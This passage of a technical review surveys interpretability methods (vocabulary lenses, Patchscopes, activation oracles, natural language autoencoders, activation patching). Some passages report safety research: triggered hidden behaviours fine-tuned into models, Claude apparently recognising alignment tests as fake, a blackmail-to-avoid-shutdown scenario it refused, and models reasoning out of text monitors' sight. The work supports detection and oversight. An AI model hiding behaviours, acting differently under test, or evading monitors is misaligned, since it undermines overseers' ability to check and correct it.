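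The ranking reversed when Gurnee and colleagues compared each lens with the model's next-token probabilities. The tuned lens was the closest at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the furthest, and did worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because the Jacobian lens isn't meant to predict the output.

The recovery scores favour lenses with varied readings, because checking the top ten tokens at 60 layers gives a lens up to 600 chances to show the right word, and irrelevant words don't lower the score. The scores measure how often a lens finds a concept that researchers already know is relevant. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for also needs to know how often a word in the list is misleading.

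### Where the improvement comes from

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review invited by Anthropic, reproduces the paper's main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. It agrees that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens but attributes most of the measured advantage to the Jacobian lens's use of later positions. Versions that use only the current position beat the logit lens by a small margin.

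The review explains this with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about him before reaching the words that determine which one is relevant. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one, so a lens that counts effects on later positions is more likely to show it. Correcting the coordinates may therefore account for less of the improvement than the usual explanation of the lens implies.

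The benchmark may understate the value of that correction because it counts a concept as found if it appears in a lens's readings at any layer, however late. Gurnee and colleagues observed that even the single-position version gave better readings than the logit lens in layers somewhat before the final ones.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examined which positions contribute most to the average. A small share of position pairs accounted for most of the effect. These were mainly pairs in which an activation affects the output at or near its own position, and pairs involving a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. When they kept only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects, the lens recovered intermediate concepts much better. The remaining positions apparently contributed mostly noise.

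### The cost of fitting the lens

Fitting a Jacobian lens requires one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so 1,000 prompts require 768,000 passes, though many can run at once. Researchers need to fit the lens only once per model, and reading an activation afterwards takes one extra matrix multiplication.

Far fewer prompts are enough. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on ten prompts beat both other lenses, and that adding more prompts brought modest gains. The replication on Qwen used 25. The same researcher also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four prompts and about an hour on eight H200 processors. That lens seemed to work reasonably well, though the researcher did not check it closely.

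People who don't want to fit a lens themselves can download one for some open models, such as those in the *Jacobian Lens* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They should check which version of the model it was fitted to. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, used an instruction-tuned Gemma model, but the available lens had been fitted to the base model. The researchers therefore fitted a new lens on 100 Wikipedia passages and kept the original as a secondary check.

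### What the averaging leaves out

An average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian for any particular prompt. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, illustrated this with four open models and worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the lens's response is

|J_l v| = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the direction's effect on the final residual stream. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The first, ρ_τ, is high if the effect points the same way at different later positions, and ρ_c is high if it points the same way in different contexts.

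Suppose a direction raises the score of "yes" by 1 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. It affects every answer, but ρ_c is 0, so the lens can't detect it. Ostrow and colleagues use the instruction "today is opposite day" to show how context can change what a direction does. The lens is therefore better at detecting concepts that the model uses in much the same way in every context.

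Yan and colleagues argue instead that the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear prediction of the final residual stream. They prove that the average Jacobian equals the slope of that prediction if activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, because a few entries take extremely large values.

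The proof also treats the final residual stream as a function of only the activation that the lens reads. This isn't true in the salt example, because the score of "pepper" depends on another position. If the theorem applied exactly, the Jacobian lens would be much closer to the tuned lens than it is in experiments. Yan and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-8B are still useful because they may explain some of the noise in early layers, where the errors from nonlinearity and from the non-Gaussian distribution were both largest.

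### Reducing the noise in early layers

Early readings could be noisy because those layers contain nothing a lens could translate into words, or because the lens fails to read what they contain. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives evidence for the second explanation. The R-lens has the same form as the Jacobian lens. It leaves the model's own computation unchanged but simplifies backpropagation to stop errors from building up over many layers, for example by treating the scale factor in each normalisation step as a constant.

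At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" by layer 2 with the R-lens, compared with layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. The R-lens also showed far fewer irrelevant tokens in early layers. In a test with 30 questions, removing the R-lens's directions for intermediate concepts generally reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions. The R-lens was no better at recovering concepts in the smallest models, but its advantage increased with model size.

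Another variant, the J++-lens, uses the same simplified backpropagation. It also sorts activations into eight groups, averages the Jacobians within each group, and combines the averages with weights chosen to recover known intermediate concepts. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested it on an unrelated problem. They gave versions of Qwen3.5-4B hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, then tried to identify each behaviour by projecting the changes in the model's weights onto the vocabulary.

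One version mentioned whales whenever a prompt was about classical music. These are the best ranks of any whale-related token, where 1 is the top of the list:

| Lens | Median rank over layers | Rank after combining all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 158 | 62 |
| Jacobian lens | 15.5 | 69 |
| J++-lens | 8.5 | 4 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens improved the median rank of relevant tokens across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved their rank in the combined list, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. In that list, an irrelevant token that ranks fifth in every layer can place above a relevant one that ranks first in some layers and hundredth in others. The J++-lens improved the combined rank over the logit lens in all 12 settings, and in 11 it put a relevant token in the top ten.

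Both newer lenses gave mixed results when they projected differences in activations instead of weights. The experiments also cover only one model, with one training run per behaviour. They do show that a word's persistence across layers is weak evidence that the word is relevant, because the Jacobian lens's errors can persist too.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's most probable next token on 60 new prompts. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did better at only 1 of 23 layers, by one rank.

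Too little data is an unlikely explanation. The first lens was fitted on 30 text sequences, and refitting it on 150 made almost no difference. Activations are often unusually large at the first positions of a sequence, and excluding the first 32 positions improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did better everywhere.

The choice of metric explains much of this result. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cautions against reading the Jacobian lens's output as a next-token prediction, because the output shows what the model could be led to say. In Anthropic's comparison on Claude, the Jacobian lens was also worst at predicting the next token, but it was best at recovering intermediate concepts. On the Mars prompt, a next-token metric would penalize a lens for correctly showing "Mars" instead of "red". The GPT-2 result therefore agrees with the original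 paper on the question it tested.

A second test on GPT-2 is harder to dismiss because it seems closer to what the Jacobian lens is for. It scored the lenses on the tokens that actually appeared one to five positions later. The Jacobian lens again did worse, by about 8 to 9 nats at every distance in GPT-2 small. (A nat is a unit of log probability, and a deficit of 8 nats means giving a token about 1/3,000 as much probability.) In GPT-2 medium, the deficit grew from about 5 nats to more than 7 as the distance increased.

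Even this test measures something the lens was not built to provide. Many of the tokens in any text are commas and words such as "of", which a list of relevant concepts would leave out. The lens also averages over many contexts, so it is not built to make its probabilities match word frequencies in a particular text. A fair comparison would test how well the lenses recover known intermediate concepts on tasks that GPT-2 can do, but the replication did not include one. GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens. It remains unclear whether the Jacobian lens is useful on models this small.

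### How common tokens inflate rank scores

Next-token rank can also make any lens look more informative than it is, because some tokens are much more common than others. For example, a lens could ignore its input and always list the vocabulary from the most to the least common token. If the 100 most common tokens make up half of all text, this lens will rank the right token 100th or better half the time, which looks impressive in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

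Real lenses partly behave like this. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector, which gives each token a constant bonus or penalty. In the failed replication, this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The original ranks had therefore made both lenses look much better than they were. The logit lens still stayed ahead at every layer, so frequency does not explain its lead.

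Frequency can also make a lens look better than it is. In the same experiment, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian matrix made the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces, so the trimmed lens was close to the imaginary one that ignores its input.

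*Silent Dissent* uses a control that reduces this problem in tests for particular concepts. The researchers measure how often an entity's name appears among the top 100 tokens, then subtract the rate for a control entity. If the right name appears in 30% of readings and the control in 12%, the corrected score is 18 percentage points. They also choose the range of layers before seeing the results, so they can't pick the most favourable layers afterwards. Like selectivity for probes, the corrected score depends on the choice of control. If the control name is much rarer than the right one, some of the difference will still come from frequency.

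## Cases in which vocabulary readings miss or misname what is there

The benchmark that favoured the Jacobian lens used only concepts that have their own token. Models also need concepts that have no single token, and a list of words can't express everything an activation contains.

### What a correct list of words leaves out

Suppose a lens shows "Mary", "John" and "debt". All three words may be accurate, but the list would be the same whether Mary owes John money or John owes Mary. It also wouldn't show whether the text affirmed or denied the debt, as with Chalmers's "kill" and "humans". A longer list wouldn't help, because a ranking of tokens has no grammar. A high score for "debt" doesn't mean the model is certain about the debt either, since it may only mean that the model is likely to use the word.

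The same words can fit more than one interpretation, which matters when researchers audit a model. In alignment evaluations of Claude, the Jacobian lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* interprets as recognition that the scenario was a test. The words alone would also fit a model that had judged one email in the scenario to be fake. The researchers had further evidence from an intervention, in which removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

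Some concepts have no token of their own. The review that Anthropic invited gives the example of the number 22. Many models split numbers into single digits, so their vocabulary contains "2" but not "22". If such a model works out 22 as an intermediate result, it probably has a direction for that number, but no vocabulary entry matches it. When a lens shows "2", a reader can't tell whether the model has represented 2, 22 or 27. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that many important concepts take several tokens, and describe extensions of the lens for longer words and phrases.

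*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common such concepts might be. Oskin built transformers with easily interpreted internal units and compared what each unit responds to with the words its output decodes to. Most feed-forward units responded selectively to particular inputs, but only about half had outputs that matched a category of words, even with a tuned lens. The concepts without a matching category tended to be abstract. The proportion may differ in ordinary transformers, because Oskin's training made the units respond sharply but did not similarly constrain their outputs.

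### Neurons that change confidence

Vocabulary projection gives no clear word for some neurons because they do not favour any word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which make the model more or less confident while rarely changing its top choice. Their output weights are large even though training penalises large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful. Yet projecting their weights onto the vocabulary shows almost no preference between tokens.

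They affect the output through the final normalisation. Suppose activations have three entries, normalisation scales every vector to length 10, and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, with unembedding rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Neither token's logit depends directly on the third entry.

| | Before normalisation | After normalisation | Score of A minus score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
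| Neuron off | (4, 3, 0) | (8, 6, 0) | 2 | 88% |
| Neuron on | (4, 3, 12) | (3.1, 2.3, 9.2) | 0.8 | 68% |

The neuron adds (0, 0, 12), which the unembedding matrix turns into a score of 0 for both tokens. But the vector is now longer, so normalisation shrinks the other two entries more, and the gap between the scores of A and B narrows.

Real unembedding matrices also map some directions of the residual stream to almost zero. A singular value decomposition ranks the directions by how much the matrix scales them. In GPT-2 small, the scaling is nearly zero for roughly the last 12 of the 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those.

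To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect on the model's loss, and in some cases most of it. The standard method of splitting a logit into contributions from separate components relies on a fixed scale, so it greatly understates what entropy neurons do.

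Researchers have found neurons in five families of models, with up to 7 billion parameters, whose output lies largely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. When a text repeats itself, these neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it doesn't. Researchers who know that vocabulary readings can miss such neurons can look for them by calculating from the weights how much of each neuron's output lies in those directions.

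### A low-visibility subspace

Whole layers can write to such directions too. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the 5% of directions to which Llama 2's unembedding matrix responds least, which is 256 of 5,120 in the model with 13 billion parameters. When Cancedda removed just these directions from the output of one early feed-forward layer, the model predicted text badly.

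The low-visibility subspace turned out to serve mainly as an attention sink, although Cancedda had expected it to hold information about the text as a whole without interfering with the prediction of the next word. The weights of an attention head must add up to 1 at every position, even when there is nothing useful to copy. Heads put the surplus weight on the first token, a marker that begins every text. Whatever a head copies from there enters the residual stream at the current position, so it should affect the next word as little as possible. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early feed-forward layer writes a very large vector at the first token, almost entirely within the low-visibility subspace. This vector directs the surplus attention of later heads to that token.

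Cancedda found support for this explanation by swapping the low-visibility parts of activations between matching positions in different texts. The first token's activation is the same in every text, so the swap changed every activation except that one. The special dependence on the last 5% of directions disappeared. It returned when Cancedda filtered only the first token.

The logit lens therefore misses something essential here, but probably not a large amount of factual information. With the sink preserved, removing a further 25% of the directions after layer 12 (those the unembedding reads least among the ones that remained) raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. The removed directions could still carry information that matters for a few texts without changing the average much.

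### Effects that pass through later layers

A direction can project clearly onto one token and still have its main effect through later layers. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the score of "red", and a later feed-forward layer responds to the feature by subtracting 3 from "red" and adding 2 to "blue". Projecting the feature onto the vocabulary gives "red", but the feature makes the model less likely to output "red" and more likely to output "blue". The projection includes only the direct effect, meaning the feature's own contribution to the final residual stream, and leaves out how later layers respond.

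Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add those responses. Suppose two modules follow the feature v, and the matrices J₁ and J₂ describe how each module's output changes when its input changes slightly. The combined effect on the final residual stream is

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

The terms are the feature itself, v, each module's response to it, and the second module's response to the first module's response. The logit lens keeps only v. Query Lens keeps every term and then applies the unembedding matrix. The Jacobian lens also includes indirect effects, but it averages them over many prompts, while Query Lens calculates them for a reference input.

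Lee and colleagues tested the method on features from sparse autoencoders. They set each feature to several fixed strengths on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. The table gives the average share of those tokens that also appeared in each lens's top 25.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
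| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

In GPT-2 small, the number of correct tokens out of 25 rose from about three to about four. Query Lens did best in every model, and its relative advantage was larger in earlier layers, where more modules come between the feature and the output. But it still missed most of the tokens the features promoted. One likely reason is that it treats each module's response as proportional to the change in its input, which is less accurate for large changes.

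A second version of Query Lens uses the autoencoder's input weights to list the tokens that should activate a feature. Its gains were much larger: in GPT-2 small, its lists contained 39.3% of the tokens that most strongly activated the features in real sentences, compared with 11.7% for the better of two logit lens versions.

Query Lens also gives lists that fit a single theme better. When GPT-5 nano rated the lists on this, the average for Qwen rose from 5.1 to 7.0 out of 10. A list with a clear theme is easier to interpret, but it can still misdescribe the feature, as "red", "crimson" and "scarlet" would in the example above.

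### English words in multilingual models

Some readings make sense but support two different accounts of the model. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked Llama 2 to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The model answered correctly with 花, but in the middle layers the logit lens showed "flower". The pattern held across many words. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40, English dominated from layers 41 to 70, and Chinese took over in the last ten.

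Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that Llama 2's middle layers use concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words, rather than that the model translates its input into English, processes it in English, and translates the result back. The training data could suggest the translation explanation, since it was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. To see how the lens could favor English without any translation, suppose one entry of an activation represents the concept of a flower and has the value 2. If the unembedding row for "flower" has a 3 in that position and the row for 花 has a 2, the scores are 6 and 4. If only these two tokens are compared, the lens gives "flower" a probability of 88%, although nothing in the activation is specifically English.

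Their geometric measurements fit this account. Until about layer 70, activations were only weakly aligned with the unembedding vectors, which means that much of their content had little to do with the next token. That content could consist of language-neutral concepts, but the measurements don't show that it does.

The vocabulary may also exaggerate the role of English. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 13% of the Russian words. When the task was to repeat a word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English, while for the other languages the probability of English rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own tokens for the words.

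Tests on other models show that the dominant language in the readings depends on training. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) found mostly Chinese readings in a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese, even when it translated from English. Readings from Aya-23, which Cohere trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, showed several languages at once, including Japanese during translation from English to Chinese, though English still had the highest probability. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in BLOOM. The mixture stayed similar whatever the input language, which the paper presents as evidence of a shared concept space. But readings would follow the training data whether a model computes in its main training language or its concepts merely lie near that language.

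Researchers have cited the same results, from Wendler and colleagues, for two different accounts. *Lost in Multilinguality* cites them for the claim that Llama 2 models think in English, while *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) lists them among the evidence for language-neutral concepts. A related observation is that late layers show fragments of words from other scripts spelled in Latin letters. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) more cautiously treats these fragments as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence about causes.

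*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compares lens readings with patching on the same prompts. With Norwegian Nynorsk as the target language, the total probability of English function words such as "the" rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. With Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5 to 10% through layer 23 and reached 97% at layer 33. Patching mostly gave the same order, with English and the Latin script appearing first and the other scripts about eight layers later.

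This is better evidence for a real English default than the "flower" reading. A language-neutral concept of a flower could easily lie near the English noun, but "the" carries too little meaning for that explanation to work well. The result is still about the language the model is preparing to write in, and a model could prepare to write English without reasoning in it. A more direct test would use English words with two meanings. If a model converted its input into English words, "bank" would merge riverbanks with financial institutions, and the model should sometimes confuse them in languages that have a separate word for each.

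### Asking the model to describe an activation

Sentences can express relations and doubts that a list of tokens can't. Patchscopes, the method of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, obtains them from a language model without further training. To find out what a model has recorded about the United States, for example, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Run a text that mentions the United States and save the activation at "States" after some layer.
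2. Transform the activation if necessary, for instance to fit a different model that will do the describing.
3. Run a second prompt, "The largest city in x", up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the activation at "x" with the saved one, let the run continue, and read the text that the model generates.

The second prompt determines what the researchers learn. When that prompt contained examples of short descriptions, Vicuna 13B described the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" as "Country in the United Kingdom" from layers 1 and 2, as a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales from layer 5, and as Diana herself from layer 6.

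Patchscopes, using a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, predicted the final output better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 onward in all four models tested. Before layer 10, it was no better than the logit lens.

Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six of 12 tasks that involved facts or common sense, and significantly less accurate on one. It correctly named a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. However, the scoring favoured Patchscopes, which succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one choice of layer in step 3, while the probe had one guess. The probe could also give only answers from its training data, so it had little chance of naming chief executives, who mostly differ between companies. The comparison shows that Patchscopes is useful when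 labelled examples are scarce, but not that it extracts more information from an activation than a well-trained probe could.

### Whether the answer was in the activation

If a saved activation is patched in at x in the prompt "The largest city in x" and the model completes it with "New York City", the activation must have identified the United States. It need not have contained New York, because the model could have looked up the city after the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can add information. They claim only that the rest of the model can decode the answer from the activation, which is similar to what a successful MLP probe shows.

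The describing model's learned associations can also override the activation. Suppose a text mentions a blue banana, but the description calls it yellow. Either the activation had lost the colour, or the describing model defaulted to the usual colour of bananas. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) addresses this bias. To find layers that reflect the text, it adds a question such as "What color is the banana?" to the original prompt and uses the logit lens to compare the scores of the colour in the text and the usual colour. If "blue" scores higher in the lens but the description gives "yellow", the error probably comes from the describing model.

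Patchscopes can also introduce its own errors. If researchers insert the activation at a later layer, traces of the placeholder "x" remain in the earlier layers, where the model can attend to them as it generates text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest this as one reason descriptions of names became less accurate after about layer 5.

### Models trained to describe activations

Newer methods train a model specifically to describe activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, another model had been trained to give hints about the secret word "tree" without saying it. The oracle reported the word and the aim of the game from that model's activations. Training on more varied tasks made the oracles better at answering questions unlike those in their training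 data.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. If the secret-word model had already told the user that the thing has bark and leaves, an oracle could recover those hints and guess "tree", so a correct answer wouldn't show that it had found the model's own record of the word. Using activations from before the first hint would make the test stricter. So would comparing the oracle with a language model that sees only the text, since an oracle that does no better has not revealed anything beyond what the text reveals.

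Part of the standard training for activation oracles is predicting the tokens before and after a series of activations, which encourages reconstruction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes several changes, including better training conversations and the use of activations from several layers and positions at once. The paper describes these changes as a partial solution and predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task.

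Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. The method needs no questions or labelled answers. One copy of the model under study turns an activation into a description, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A description that could apply to any activation would receive little reward, so the training makes the describing model less likely to rely entirely on general knowledge.

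Training one copy of a model to describe an activation and a second copy to rebuild it from the description does not directly reward true descriptions. The two copies could develop a code in which "the user is angry" stands for a question about chemistry, and still rebuild the activation well. A description could also mix accurate details with invented ones that the second copy has learned to ignore. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the training does not explicitly encourage faithful explanations, but they found that the explanations became more informative during training in three Claude models. They also checked their case studies with other methods.

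An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows why describing an activation in a sentence can be worth the extra risk of error. In one test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused and never mentioned that the situation might be a test. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the autoencoder's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That is far more specific than "fake" or "fictional" from a lens, but it is also easier to over-interpret, because the wording comes from the copy of the model that writes the description, and the activation may support only part of it.

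Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One motive is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read the written text can catch less. Lindsey argues this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

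## Experiments on interventions that create unnatural internal states

An intervention shows how a model ordinarily computes only if the model could have produced the altered activation itself. Training shapes the model's response to activations that occur during training, and its response to any others is more or less accidental. Researchers call an activation off-distribution if ordinary inputs produce nothing like it.

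### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose an attention head outputs 9 when the first name is the repeated one and 11 when the second is. A later layer subtracts 10 and uses the result, −1 or 1, to determine where to attend. To measure how much the model relies on this head, we have to replace its output with something:

| Replacement | Head's output | Signal in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 |
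| Mean over many prompts | 10 | 0 |
| Value from a random prompt | 9 or 11 | −1 or 1 |
| Original value plus random noise | 13, for example | 3 |

Setting the value to zero is the worst choice here, because the later layer then receives the signal for "first" at ten times its usual strength. Using the mean gives a signal of 0, which favours neither name but never occurs in ordinary runs, so the later layer could react unpredictably. A value from a random prompt is natural, but half the time it gives the wrong signal for the sentence, and noise can produce almost any signal.

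*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why replacing a component's activation can make a model perform worse. Deletion removes information the component carried. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or may contradict the model's other activations. Only the effect of deletion shows what the component contributed. Taking the replacement from a counterfactual prompt that shares most of its words with the original limits the contradictions, but researchers must design such prompts for each task, and for some tasks no suitable pairs exist.

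### Noise compared with token replacement

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting the prompt that receives the clean activations, to test how much the choice matters. One adds strong Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key tokens. The other replaces those tokens with similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in".

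They first looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using 145 pairs of prompts and restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which matched an influential earlier claim that facts are recalled in the early-middle layers. With token replacement, the peak almost disappeared. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

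On IOI, the two methods picked out different sets of heads in GPT-2 small. With noise, head 0.10 appeared to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. The heads that copy the right name put 58% of their attention on that name in clean runs, but with noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

An even split could mean that the noise broke the mechanism, or that it only removed the information about which name is repeated. The S-Inhibition heads carry this information to the heads that copy the name, so restoring their clean values should repair the answer if only that information was lost. Doing so restored the whole logit difference after token replacement (a normalised score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so the noise must have disturbed something else as well.

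Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever suitable pairs of prompts exist. They don't claim that results from noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak. Two corruption methods can disagree without either being wrong. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name, they missed most of the heads that copy the right name. They found nearly all of these heads when they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, because the patches then traced different information.

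### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

Taking replacement values from real prompts doesn't guarantee a natural activation if we replace only part of it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a disc. Suppose activations have two entries, and the natural activations for some class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Two of them are c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r), both on the edge. If we take the first entry from one and the second entry from the other, we get c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

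√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

so it lies outside the disc, although both of its entries occur in natural activations.

The same problem affects almost every shape. If patching never leads out of a set of activations, the set must contain every combination of values that the entries take separately, because we can build any such combination by patching one entry at a time. The only convex sets with this property are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Natural activations are unlikely to fill such a box, because their entries are correlated. However, the proof shows only that some patches leave the natural set, not that most do. For example, patching between c + (r/2, 0) and c + (0, r/2) gives a point well inside the disc.

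Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation;
- reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, which replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it;
- a version of distributed alignment search (explained below), which exchanges a trained part of the activation between two runs.

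Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones by earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two natural sets. Even methods that reliably produce the intended behaviour created unnatural activations, so a high success rate is not evidence that an activation is natural. Grant and colleagues add that these measurements don't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

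### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural activation is harmless for most purposes if what is unnatural about it does not affect later computation. For example, if a weight matrix W maps a direction v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh, so adding v to the activation h does not change the result. An unnatural activation can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number. Replacing 5 with 2 may then create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but it does not change the output.

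Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it undermines the claim that the experiment is meant to support. The main danger is a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They illustrate this with activations of four entries (a, b, c, d) that feed three units. Each unit outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
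- unit 2: b − 0.5
- unit 3: a + b − c − d

The network chooses class A if the three outputs add up to more than 0. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the class B activations should turn them into class A:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
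|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both decisions change to A, the first only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, and the second through unit 1, which is also active on natural class A inputs. The intervention appears to work perfectly if only the decisions are checked.

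To check the explanation, Grant and colleagues move each patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. The total then falls to 0, which they take to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the nearest mixture in both cases is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural class A activations, and the network doesn't assign that point to class A either. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, which is also a weakness of mean ablation.

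An intervention can have side effects that appear only when the context changes, so testing it on one set of prompts doesn't rule out different behaviour on others. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. The first patched activation still leads to A when the context value is below 0.75, but between 0.75 and 1 it leads to C, which no natural activation would do in that range.

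How much a hidden pathway matters depends on the claim being made. If the goal is only to find a vector that makes the network choose A, one that works through unit 3 is as good as any other. But a researcher who used that vector to explain how the network normally recognises class A would draw the wrong conclusion.

### Distributed alignment search

Patching whole heads or single neurons is too coarse if a property lies along a direction that runs through many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training. For a property with two values, such as whether the repeated name came first or second, it works as follows:

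1. Collect pairs of prompts, a target and a source. For each pair, work out what the model should answer on the target if the property had the value it has in the source.
2. Start with a random direction v of length 1, and replace the target activation's component along v with the source's:

   h ← h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)v

3. Adjust v, but not the model, to make the expected answer more likely.
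4. Test v on new pairs. The share of cases in which the model gives the expected answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

More general versions transform the whole activation, assign a block of the transformed entries to each variable in a proposed procedure, exchange one block, and then reverse the transformation. Researchers usually require the transformation to be linear, because an unrestricted one can make almost any procedure fit.

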